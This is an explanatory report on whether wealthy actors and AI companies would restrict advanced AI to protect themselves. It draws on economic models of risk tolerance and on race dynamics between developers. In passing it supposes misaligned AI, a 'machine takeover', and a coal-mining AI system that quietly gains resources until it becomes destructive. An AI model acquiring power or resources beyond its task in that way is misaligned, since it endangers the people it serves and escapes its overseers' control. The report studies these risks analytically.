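# Would Wealthy Actors Restrict Advanced AI to Protect Themselves, and Who Would Bear the Costs of AI Risk?

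## The claim, and the kinds of restriction and harm it covers

Companies in several countries are building artificial intelligence (AI) systems that take over more and more of people's work. Some AI researchers and company leaders think later versions could cause a disaster, such as a wave of cyberattacks, a mass loss of income or, at worst, human extinction. Governments and companies can lower these risks by restricting the technology, for example by slowing its development or limiting who may use it. But restrictions take money and power away from some people, so it matters who would want them.

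One answer begins with self-interest. The rich and powerful have a great deal to lose, the reasoning goes, so they will rein in AI before it harms them, and everyone else will be safe along with them. "Wealthy actors" here means people or firms with enough money to influence AI policy or development. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Wealthy actors have more to lose from an AI disaster than other people do.
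2. They will see the danger in time.
3. They can restrict AI.
4. The restriction they choose will also protect everyone else.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. Premise 1 also relies on the seldom-stated assumption that people with more to lose take fewer risks, which needs support from the economics of wealth and risk. Premise 4 is easy to overlook. It seems to hold automatically when the danger is extinction, since nobody can prevent extinction for himself alone. But when the danger is smaller, a wealthy actor may be able to protect one household or company without reducing the danger itself.

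People draw two conclusions from this starting point. The hopeful one is that elites will keep AI safe because they want to live, and the suspicious one is that elites invoke danger to keep AI for themselves. People on both sides assume premise 3 but disagree about premise 4.

### The hopeful version

Luke Muehlhauser wrote an early version of the hopeful claim in *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* (2013). At the time, he ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from very capable AI. He asked readers of LessWrong, an online forum, whether the world could trust its corporate and government leaders to handle human-level AI without the special efforts that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky thought necessary.

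He sketched an "argument for hope" but did not endorse any of it, and he credited its basic structure to the researcher Carl Shulman. The argument is that visible signals will probably come before human-level AI, that if they do, elites will probably take safety measures, and that if elites take safety measures, things will go fine.

Muehlhauser supported the claim that elites respond to warnings by citing the effective measures taken against asteroids and the large resources going into climate change. He added that people who care only about themselves and their own group still have reason to want AI risk lowered, which may be less true of climate change. This is his closest point to premise 1, but he did not elaborate. Presumably he meant that wealth can protect a person from much of the harm of a warmer climate but not from a machine takeover. He supported the claim that signals will come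 by noting that new ideas often need years of small adjustments before they work, and that performance in vision, speech and games had mostly climbed smoothly. He gave the least support for the claim that safety measures would work, saying that leaders could use simple markers such as Nobel prizes to find good advice, that early AI systems might help solve the safety problems of later ones, and that arms races might not be insurmountable.

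Muehlhauser was "not very comforted". He wrote that elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and he saw a more than 10 percent chance that AI would arrive without visible signals. He also expected whatever measures elites took to fall short. His examples of failure were the 2008 financial crisis, the Iraq War and climate change. He used climate change both as an example of a danger that attracts large resources and as one that elites have mishandled, which suggests that these analogies are weak evidence of how elites would respond to AI.

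His worry about warning seems less pressing than it did in 2013, and Premise 2 looks stronger, at least for the people closest to the technology. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, points out that four of the people racing to build more dangerous AI say it poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity. But they are still building it, so the premise now gives less reason to expect them to restrict AI. Grace asks, fairly hopefully, what exactly would stop people that powerful from arranging a mutual pause if they wanted one.

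Muehlhauser's own answer to the original question, in his June 2013 follow-up *Elites and AI*, was "probably not". Most of the follow-up collects other people's opinions, which he described as unrepresentative and weak evidence. They are still useful because together they include most of the reasons that people on either side give today.

Anna Salamon, then a MIRI researcher, made the clearest case for hope. She said, "If AI runs away and kills everyone, there's nobody who profits", whereas somebody would have profited if Germany had built the atomic bomb first and conquered the world. She concluded that rivals have a strong incentive to solve the problem together. Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, added that even people who care nothing for the far future would want to prevent a catastrophe in their own lifetimes. He also thought that the most powerful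 people tend to be the most rational. Paul Christiano argued from ordinary commercial incentives that a company whose AI systems are hard to control has about as much reason to fix that as to make them more capable. He expected each new control problem to resemble a slightly easier one that people had already faced, but he also listed ways this could go wrong.

On the pessimistic side, the cryptographer Wei Dai expected mainstream elites to try to slow AI down at the last minute, probably too late. The philosopher Ken Taylor recalled that nuclear technology arose in wartime, when the odds of using it well were low, and thought superhuman AI would arrive in no better setting. The economist James Miller gave two reasons why danger might not lead to caution. First, two militaries might each prefer that both go slowly, yet each would speed up whatever it expected the other to do. Second, a private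 investor might treat AI like a racehorse that has poor odds and will end the world if it loses. The investor would bet everything, because losing the money wouldn't matter if the world ended.

Miller's racehorse example directly challenges premise 1. Someone who weighs only the outcomes in which money is still worth having will care less about a disaster the more complete it is. Few people are quite like that, and an investor who values being alive, or has children, would not take the bet so lightly. The economist Robin Hanson called Miller's assumptions extreme and unlikely but gave no reasons.

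Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, was pessimistic on the whole, but he took heart from the American decision to give up biological weapons without preconditions. The weapons were hard to develop but easy to copy, so rogue states or terrorists could end up with them. A powerful government gave up a technology because it expected weaker parties to gain from it, which is the kind of self-interest that the hopeful version of the claim depends on.

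### The suspicious version

In May 2023 a group of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement asking governments to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) objected in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published on the website of fast.ai, Howard's AI research and teaching group. They read history as showing that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology and use it to gather power and wealth. They argued that the executives who signed were best placed to do that with AI, and that the regulations those executives had proposed "would further cement their power".

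Lazar and two colleagues also argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut their data centres at once and hand everything to national governments. Since the leaders had not, the three inferred that most of them probably thought the danger was some way off. In that case, they argued, priority should go to harms already under way, such as growing inequality, and to the danger of a "rogue human" using AI, which they thought was far more likely than a rogue machine and would come much sooner. They also wanted the public to decide whether anyone should build such systems at all.

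This argument is a serious account of who would gain from a rule, but it is weaker evidence about motives. Lazar and colleagues did not name the regulations they had in mind, and an executive may keep building something he fears without acting in bad faith. Later critics have been blunter about motive. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported a post by David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, who accused the AI company Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry bends the rules to its own advantage. Lazar and colleagues shared Sacks's suspicion but agreed with him on little else. He was defending startups against state regulation, whereas they wanted more precaution and more public control.

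The usual reply is that motives are beside the point. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has an entry headed *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*. According to that entry, nobody can find out whether AI will kill people by arguing about executives' schemes. That is right about the danger, but it doesn't settle how to respond. An executive can be sincere about a real threat and still favour the response that leaves his own company in charge, in which case both versions of the argument are partly true.

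### Two kinds of restriction, two kinds of harm

Much of the disagreement comes from using "restrict" to mean two different things. *Restraint* limits how much dangerous AI anyone has, as a pause binding all developers would. *Exclusive access* keeps powerful AI from others while its holders go on using it, as when a company reserves its strongest model for itself and a few customers. Lazar and colleagues' demand to the industry leaders includes both possibilities. Shutting the data centres would be restraint, while handing them to governments that kept them running would transfer exclusive access to those governments.

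Talk of keeping AI "under control" can obscure the difference. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, control always belongs to someone in particular, and one group can have it when another has lost it. A company with exclusive access might truthfully report that its AI is under control while its competitors, customers and the public have no say over what the AI does.

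Harms divide in a similar way. A *shared harm* is one that nobody can avoid by spending money, such as human extinction. An *avoidable harm* is one that money can reduce or shift to others. For example, a large bank can pay for a strong security team to stop cyberattacks, and the attackers may then turn to a small clinic that can't afford one. If the attackers used a model that a company had released carelessly, the clinic's loss is an externality, a harm from someone's action that falls on other people.

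| | Shared harm (for example, extinction) | Avoidable harm (for example, a cyberattack) |
|---|---|---|
| **Restraint** (for example, a pause that binds all developers) | **Who gains:** everyone, rich or poor, through a lower risk of death. **Who is exposed:** everyone, to whatever risk remains; AI companies also lose profits. | **Who gains:** mainly people who could not have paid for protection. **Who is exposed:** AI companies, to lost profits; would-be users, who go without the benefits. |
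| **Exclusive access** (for example, a model reserved for its maker and chosen customers) | **Who gains:** the holders, in profit and power; everyone, if the danger came from outsiders. **Who is exposed:** everyone, holders included, if the holders' own system goes wrong. | **Who gains:** the holders, who have both the AI and the money for protection. **Who is exposed:** everyone else, to the remaining harm and to the holders' power. |

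The hopeful version is most convincing for restraint against a shared harm, where Salamon's remark that nobody profits is true and premise 4 follows almost automatically. The wealthy would be harder to persuade to accept restraint against an avoidable harm, because they would give up income mainly to protect people who cannot protect themselves.

Whether exclusive access protects against a shared harm depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes from terrorists or reckless amateurs, keeping the strongest models away from them protects everyone. If it comes from misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, the holders still have the dangerous system and may well feel safer than they are. The suspicious version of the claim fits exclusive access against an avoidable harm, where the holders lose little and gain a lot, possibly including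 the means to seize power.

### Whose interests, and how few hands

"Elites" is too broad a term for this argument. AI owners, the people whose wealth lies in AI companies, would lose heavily from restraint but could profit from exclusive access. Their interests also differ from one another. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) examines four futures for the AI market and finds that firms supplying chips and computing power do well in all of them, while the companies developing the leading models are well placed in only one. A firm that rents out computers wants many customers, so it has less reason to want AI confined to a few.

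Other wealthy people, such as those with fortunes in land or retail, have less to gain from exclusive access and share the risk of extinction in full. They look like natural supporters of restraint, but they do not own the machines. Heads of government can use the law to bind every company in a country at once. They also have rivals abroad, so the problem of Miller's two militaries falls mainly on them. They are not entirely independent of the AI owners either. *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments* (Free Press Journal, 2026) describes a report warning that Western governments increasingly depend on private AI firms for security capabilities.

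The best single measure of how few organisations would have to agree for premise 3 to hold is ownership of computing power, or "compute", because training and running a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The estimate does not cover every owner, and it converts different chips into a common unit that only roughly reflects their performance.

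The companies that own chips are also not always the ones that use them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute together used probably less than half of the world total at the end of 2025. The leading developers' share is rising. If the top two started with 20 percent and their compute grew a third faster than the world total, they would be using about 80 percent within five years.

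Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures the concentration of frontier AI with an index that adds up the squares of market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American regulators call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Use of frontier models scored only about 1,150 in July 2026, roughly the score of nine equal firms, although the data come from a single platform that routes requests to different models. Grouping the developers of frontier models by country gives a provisional score of about 5,500 for 2026, because nearly all of them are American or Chinese. AI chips are distributed even more unevenly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of global AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

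Five companies and two governments could therefore restrict a great deal of future AI if they agreed to. They would have less control over models already released. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, accounted for about 66 percent of activity on the platform Akimitsu studied, and no owner can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

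## Whether richer people should accept less risk of catastrophe

A few companies own most of the world's AI chips, which gives them the means to restrict AI but not a motive. In the hopeful version of the argument, the motive comes from premise 1, that wealthy actors have more to lose, and the assumption that people with more to lose take fewer risks. Economists commonly examine that assumption by asking how much extra income would persuade a person to accept a slightly higher chance of dying, and how the answer changes as the person gets richer.

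Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth, applied this method to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper published in a journal in 2024. He concluded that rich people should be much less willing than poor people to gamble on AI. This follows if extra money soon stops mattering to the rich and if AI brings them nothing but money. Both conditions are doubtful, especially for people who own AI companies.

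### How Jones's model works

Suppose that using advanced AI makes everyone's consumption grow at a rate *g*, say 10 percent a year, and that each year of use carries a probability *d* of killing everyone. The only decision is how many years, *T*, to use it. Consumption per person starts at c₀ and ends at c = c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity survives is e^(−dT). Jones simplifies by assuming that all the growth and risk arrive at once, so if humanity survives, each person consumes *c* every year from then on.

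Utility, written u(c), is the satisfaction a person gets from a year of consuming *c*, and being dead counts as zero. One more year of AI puts u(c) at risk with probability *d*. In return, consumption grows by a fraction *g*, which is worth g × u′(c)c, where u′(c) is the satisfaction from one more dollar. The size of the population and the rate at which people discount the future multiply both sides equally, so they cancel out. Using AI is therefore worthwhile as long as

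v(c) ≤ g/d, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c)c).

v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones sets it at about 6 for the average American. A typical official figure for the value of a life is $10 million, or $250,000 a year for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, which is about six times the average annual consumption of roughly $40,000 in his calculation. If *g* is 10 percent and *d* is 1 percent, g/d is 10, so people should use AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. If *d* is 2 percent, g/d is only 5, which is already below v, so they should never switch it on.

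How quickly v rises depends on the shape of the utility function. Jones uses a form that is common in economics:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1.

The constant ū makes life preferable to death. The curvature, γ, measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1 ("log utility"), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, however rich the person already is. When γ is above 1, satisfaction levels off towards a ceiling, ū, that no fortune can exceed. Putting this function into the formula for v gives

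v(c) = ūc^(γ−1) − 1/(γ−1), or ū + log c when γ = 1.

In both cases v rises with consumption. A year of life gives a richer person more satisfaction, while another 1 percent of consumption adds no more than it would for a poorer person, and less if γ is above 1. Jones made the same point in a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), saying that he did not need a fourth flat-screen television but did need more days of life to enjoy the Bay Area.

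Small changes in γ greatly change the best choice in Jones's model. With *d* at 1 percent and log utility (γ = 1), the best choice is to use AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a 4 percent chance of extinction. With γ at 3, those figures fall to 2.4 years, 27 percent and 2 percent. If *d* is 2 percent, the best choice at each of these values of γ is not to use AI at all.

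Jones made up both values of *d* for illustration, so none of these results is a forecast. In the talk, he did conclude from them that his own preferences could not be logarithmic, because he would never take a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. He said a γ of 2 or 3 looked more sensible.

### From average people to rich people

Everyone in the model consumes the same amount, but Jones also uses the formula for v to compare people at different incomes. People in the poorest countries, and people on low incomes in the United States, would gain a great deal from higher living standards, so they would be more willing to risk their lives for that gain. Rich people would be "much less willing to take such gambles". Jones gives no figures for particular levels of wealth.

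The author used the formula to calculate the figures in the table below, which are not results that Jones published, assuming that AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent a year and that v is 6 at average American consumption. The highest yearly risk of extinction that a person should accept is then 10 percent divided by that person's v. For γ = 2, v equals 6 at the average when ū is 7, so v = 7c − 1, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of the average.

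| Consumption (US average = 1) | v, log utility | Highest acceptable yearly risk, log utility | v, γ = 2 | Highest acceptable yearly risk, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 1.9% | 2.5 | 4.0% |
| 1 | 6.0 | 1.7% | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 1.2% | 69 | 0.14% |

With γ at 2, the person ten times as rich as average should accept less than a tenth of the risk that the average person should, which is the kind of caution the hopeful argument needs. With log utility (γ = 1), the rich person is only slightly more cautious, and a modest difference in what the two people expect from AI would cancel that effect. The model therefore supports expecting the rich to be much more cautious only if γ is well above 1.

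### Evidence from what people pay for safety

Economists can check part of this against behaviour by measuring how much people will pay, or how much pay they will give up, to lower their risk of death, and how that amount changes with income. The income elasticity of the value of life is the percentage by which the amount rises when income rises by 1 percent. The elasticity must be above 1 for v to rise with wealth, because the value of life must grow faster than income. In Jones's formula, the elasticity equals γ + 1/v, which for the average American is about 2.2 if γ is 2 and about 1.2 with log utility.

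Most estimates are lower. Hammitt, Liu and Liu (2022), in *Is Survival a Luxury Good?*, studied how much extra pay workers in Taiwan received for more dangerous jobs between 1982 and 1997. The estimated value of a life rose fivefold over those years while household earnings rose by 60 percent, which suggests an elasticity of at least two. But workers choose their jobs, and this affects the measured value. After correcting for it, Hammitt and his colleagues estimated an elasticity between 0.65 and 0.91. They report that most earlier estimates were between about 0.5 and 1.

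If the elasticity is exactly 1, v is the same for everybody, and rich and average people should accept the same risk for the same percentage growth. If it is 0.5 at every income level, v falls to 1.9 at ten times average consumption. A person at that level should then accept a yearly risk of about 5 percent, three times as much as the average person, which would reverse Jones's conclusion.

This conflict predates the debate about AI. In *The Value of a Statistical Life and the Coefficient of Relative Risk Aversion*, Kaplow noted that studies of financial markets imply a γ above 1, often far above, and that a high γ implies an equally high income elasticity. Yet the elasticity estimates he cited from labour and product markets were only 0.5 to 0.6. He called this an anomaly. People seem to treat risks to their money and to their lives in ways that one utility function cannot easily describe.

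Neither body of evidence covers billionaires weighing the risk of a global catastrophe. The Taiwanese workers faced risks of a few deaths per 10,000 people a year. Some researchers have also found elasticities above 1. Hammitt and colleagues cite one wage study where the elasticity averaged 1.4, falling from 2.2 among the lowest-paid tenth of workers to 1.2 among the highest-paid. Whole societies behave more as Jones's model predicts. Countries spend a growing share of their income on health as they get richer. In earlier work, Jones and a co-author explained that this happens because extra consumption loses value faster than extra years of life do, as Nick Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026).

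Even when the elasticity is low, a rich person will pay more dollars for safety than a poor one. If AI gave everyone the same dollar amount, the rich would be more cautious at any elasticity above zero. Jones made this equal-dollar argument in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, where he observed that an extra thousand dollars is worth more to a poor person. But nobody expects AI to pay out equal sums, and the people deciding how fast to build it probably expect to gain the most.

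### What AI owners stand to gain

The model gives everyone the same *g*, but an AI owner whose company succeeds would do far better than the economy as a whole. By the formula, with γ at 2, a person at ten times average consumption would need growth of about 115 percent a year before he should accept the average person's 1.7 percent risk. With log utility, growth of 14 percent a year would be enough.

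The 115 percent figure understates how cautious someone with a γ of 2 should be, because the formula applies to small steps. At ten times the average, this person's utility is already 6.9 out of a possible 7. Even infinite wealth would add only 0.1, which justifies a one-off risk of at most 1.4 percent, so no profit could justify a 1.7 percent risk in a single step. A founder with log utility, by contrast, becomes less cautious than everyone else if his prospects are only slightly better than theirs, and shareholders in a fast-growing AI company could reasonably expect more than 14 percent a year.

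There is reason to think the very rich are closer to the log case. Utility in Jones's model comes only from consumption, and the largest fortunes are far bigger than anyone could spend on himself. Carroll (1998), in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, argued that the richest households' saving can't be explained if wealth serves only to pay for consumption, whether their own or their heirs'. The simplest explanation that fit the facts was that people want wealth for its own sake, or that unspent wealth gives them something else, such as power or status. Such people still have reason to want more money when further consumption would add little.

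Wanting wealth for itself may also make people bolder as they get richer. *Portfolios of the Rich* sets out three possible explanations for the risky investments of wealthy households. Some people may like risk, and the lucky ones become rich. Entrepreneurs may have to put their own money into their businesses because outside finance is hard to get. Or wealth may be a luxury good, in which case people become less averse to risk as they get richer. The paper's evidence favoured the second and third explanations over the first.

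A love of risk could still matter among AI founders, a small group who are unusual even among the rich, since cautious people seldom start companies to build something they think might kill everyone. In the SIEPR article, Jones said that if the entrepreneurs designing these systems are very tolerant of risk, they may be more willing to gamble than the average person. Bostrom notes that some people may also have personal reasons to hurry, such as glory, profit or influence.

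Jones's model includes none of these motives, nor the kind of rivalry Miller described. Nobody in the model gains power over anyone else or loses a position to a competitor.

Unequal gains create another problem, unrelated to the owners' psychology. Jones's formula doesn't depend on population because the people who face the risk also share the growth. When a company's owners make the decision, they receive an outsized share of the growth, while everyone bears the risk of death. Somebody who gains nothing from AI has a *g* of zero and should accept no risk, however rich or poor he is. In slides for a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones wrote that AI companies "do not internalize the risks to all of us", meaning that they don't take the danger to other people into account.

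Jones's conclusion applies better to other wealthy people, who would probably share in general growth but not in AI owners' profits. If γ is 2, they should be among the strongest supporters of restraint.

### The prospect of a longer life

In the second half of *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones asks what one-time risk of extinction people should accept in return for permanently faster growth. He assumes that consumption grows at 2 percent a year without AI and 10 percent with it. He also assumes that without AI, 1 percent of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years. The answer depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. AI is worth using if the extinction risk is below 4.9 percent when γ is 2, or below 1.9 percent when γ is 3.

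Jones then supposes that the same AI also cures enough disease to halve the death rate, so that people live to 200 on average. The cutoff rises from 4.9 to 29 percent for γ = 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 percent for γ = 3. An AI that delivered infinite consumption but no medical progress would raise the cutoff for γ = 2 only to 7.1 percent. The ceiling on utility limits the value of extra consumption but not of extra years of life, which Jones describes as "in the same units" as the risk of extinction.

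A short calculation reproduces the size of the jump. Jones discounts the future at 1 percent a year, and the death rate adds another 1 percent, so a steady stream of satisfaction is worth 1/0.02, or 50 times its annual value. Halving the death rate to 0.5 percent raises that to 1/0.015, or about 67 times. A person offered 67 in place of 50 should accept up to a 25 percent chance of losing everything, even if consumption never rises.

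Longer life matters for the hopeful argument because its benefit hardly shrinks with wealth. A rich person can already buy most of what money can buy, but not a doubled lifespan. Jones did not calculate separate cutoffs for rich and poor, so the figures here are this report's own calculations from his formula, with γ set to 2. Without longer lives, the highest acceptable one-time risk is 10 percent at half the average consumption, 4.9 percent at the average and 0.5 percent at ten times the average. With the death rate halved, the figures are 33, 29 and 25 percent. A person consuming ten times the average would therefore accept about a tenth of the risk that the average person would accept without longer lives, but nearly as much as the average person with the death rate halved.

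Bostrom reaches similar results with a different method, counting only the interests of people alive now. He first considers a simple choice between launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) immediately and never launching it. If the average person has 40 years left without it and would have 1,400 years if all went well, launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance of annihilation is below 97 percent. He then adds the option of waiting while safety improves, a preference for benefits that come sooner, and the declining value of each extra year of life. With these additions, the best plan is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it fully.

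Bostrom also says that, other things equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should want superintelligence sooner than people who are comfortable and secure. On wealth alone, he agrees with Jones. But wealth and age often go together, and an 80-year-old billionaire has a pleasant life to lose and little time left to wait for superintelligence. Bostrom points out that old people may also prefer a later date for their grandchildren's sake.

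Purely selfish people may be a particular danger. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should take even riskier gambles. This is presumably because they expect to die within decades anyway, whereas humanity would also lose all later generations. If so, Muehlhauser is right that even self-interested elites have reason to want AI risk lowered, but they may not have reason to wait until it is low before deploying AGI.

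All these figures assume that the medical progress depends on the dangerous AI. If it doesn't, the case for waiting is stronger. Bostrom notes that effective anti-ageing treatment from another source could make the best launch date considerably later. In his San Francisco talk, Jones recommended more work on narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins and can help with medicine. A rich person who wants a longer life could, without contradiction, pay for such tools and support a pause on other AI development.

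### How much a selfish society should pay for safety

Accepting a risk and paying to reduce it are different decisions. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will arrive and asks how much people who care only about their own lives should spend to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American economic output per head. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3 percent of people.

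The answer also depends on how much spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main example, the risk of extinction is 1 percent over ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. Optimal spending in the model is then 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which would cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent, because the risk was tiny or the spending did little good.

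Those percentages look too high for the inputs behind them. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000 at present incomes. Cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point would be worth only about $33,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million. The model seems to produce the higher percentages by comparing ten-year blocks of spending with a value of life measured in single years of consumption. The conclusion would hold if the risk were higher. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimates of the existential risk were 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. At 5 percent, with his other assumptions unchanged, spending a full year's GDP would cost about $85,000 per person and buy safety worth about $125,000.

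Actual spending on AI safety is small compared with any of these estimates. In the San Francisco talk, Jones guessed that all the companies together spent perhaps $1 billion a year on it, and said selfish concern alone would easily justify $100 billion. His May 2026 slides repeat the $100 billion figure, which is about a third of 1 percent of American GDP. Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, puts the higher target, 1 percent of GDP, at more than $310 billion a year.

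If wealth and self-interest were enough to make people pay for safety, the gap should be smaller than this. Part of the explanation is that Jones's model describes a whole society in which everyone contributes, while a rich individual decides alone. Suppose someone consumes $10 million a year and values the rest of his life at 180 times that amount, the ratio Jones uses for the average American. He should pay at most $18 million to eliminate a 1 percent risk of extinction. Raising $100 billion a year would take more than 5,000 such people, each paying that much every year, and any one of them would be just as safe if the others paid his share.

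## Why developers who fear a catastrophe may still risk it

A company that stops building a dangerous AI system gives up its own profits to make everyone safer, so it has the same reason to leave the sacrifice to others as a rich person asked to pay for AI safety. *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by Grace for AI Impacts, a group that researches the long-run effects of AI, discusses this problem. It responds to the idea that almost nobody would want to deploy an AI system that might well end humanity.

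### Counting only part of the danger

Most of the harm from extinction would fall on other people, so developers who weigh the risk of extinction against private gain will take more risk than is good for humanity. They will do so even if they care about human survival, as long as the danger is uncertain or distant, they benefit in the meantime, and they don't value humanity's survival enormously more than their other interests.

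Grace gives the example of a person who must either deploy the largest model yet or call off the project, and who sees a 1 percent chance that this model is the dangerous one. He values humanity's future a great deal, but no more than ten times as much as his career. A 1 percent risk to humanity therefore matters to him at most as much as losing a tenth of his career, and calling off the project would harm his career more than that.

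Grace adds that a developer who expects rivals to go ahead anyway has even less reason to stop. Suppose a company's next model brings a 1 percent chance of disaster, but rivals would create a 0.9 percent chance if the company stopped. Stopping then removes only 0.1 percentage points of risk. If the company's founder, like the rich person in the earlier example, would pay at most $18 million to remove a 1 percent risk, removing 0.1 points is worth only $1.8 million to him. If he expects to earn more than that from the model, he will build it.

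The same 0.1 percentage points of risk cost other people far more in total. At the official value of $10 million per life, the cost is $10,000 for each American, or about $3.4 trillion for the country. Expecting rivals to proceed reduces the founder's estimate of the cost by a factor of ten, while ignoring other Americans reduces it by a factor of almost two million.

By the same calculation, whether an agreement would help depends on how much the founder stands to earn. If he stood to earn $10 million, he would refuse to stop alone but would gladly sign a pause that bound every developer, because it would remove the full 1 percent risk. If he stood to earn $1 billion, he would sign only if he put the chance of disaster above about 56 percent. That figure is based on every dollar being equally valuable to him. On Jones's reasoning, later dollars should matter less, so the figure probably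 overstates his resistance. Still, fear for his own life may not be enough to make a very successful founder want even a mutual pause.

Grace expected such situations to be common because the harm might come decades after the decision that caused it, and people usually care less about strangers in the future than about themselves now. For example, an AI system that mines coal very aggressively could serve a mining company well for years before it gained enough resources to become destructive. Grace was explaining this behaviour, not excusing it. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) wrote that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding too much regulation.

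### How a race erodes precautions

The founder calculates as if his rivals' 0.9 percent were fixed, but they are making the same calculation about him. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what happens when every developer responds to the others.

In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

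A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Miller's racehorse investor, who loses his money in both cases, has an enmity of 1.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the cut gains the team εse/µ. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has now added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the cost are equal, which happens at

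s = µ/(en),

or at complete safety if µ is at least *en*. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice alone.

The value of µ reflects how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is 1, a team with no ability and no precautions ties with the ablest possible team taking every precaution. For that case, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

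| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, the risk rises with more teams, more hostility between them and, less obviously, more information about capabilities. A team that knows it is weak will drop its precautions to catch up. When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leading team can be only as careful as its lead allows. Its level of safety is Δ/e, where Δ is the gap in capability between the top two teams and e is the level of hostility between teams. If the second team is close behind, the leader has to take nearly as much risk as it would with no precautions.

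Adding teams can slightly reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With µ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent. In that case, only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

AI companies today are probably closest to the last column of the table. They publish test results and can try each other's products, but they have unreleased models that rivals cannot examine.

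### Whether fewer developers would be more careful

Armstrong and colleagues thought the best way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage groups to merge. In their model, going from five fully hostile teams to two that know each other's strength lowers the chance of disaster from 83 to 67 percent, which is still very high. The size of the lead matters more. When teams are fully hostile (an enmity of 1), a leader ahead by 0.1 runs a 90 percent risk of disaster, while a leader ahead by 0.9 runs a 10 percent risk.

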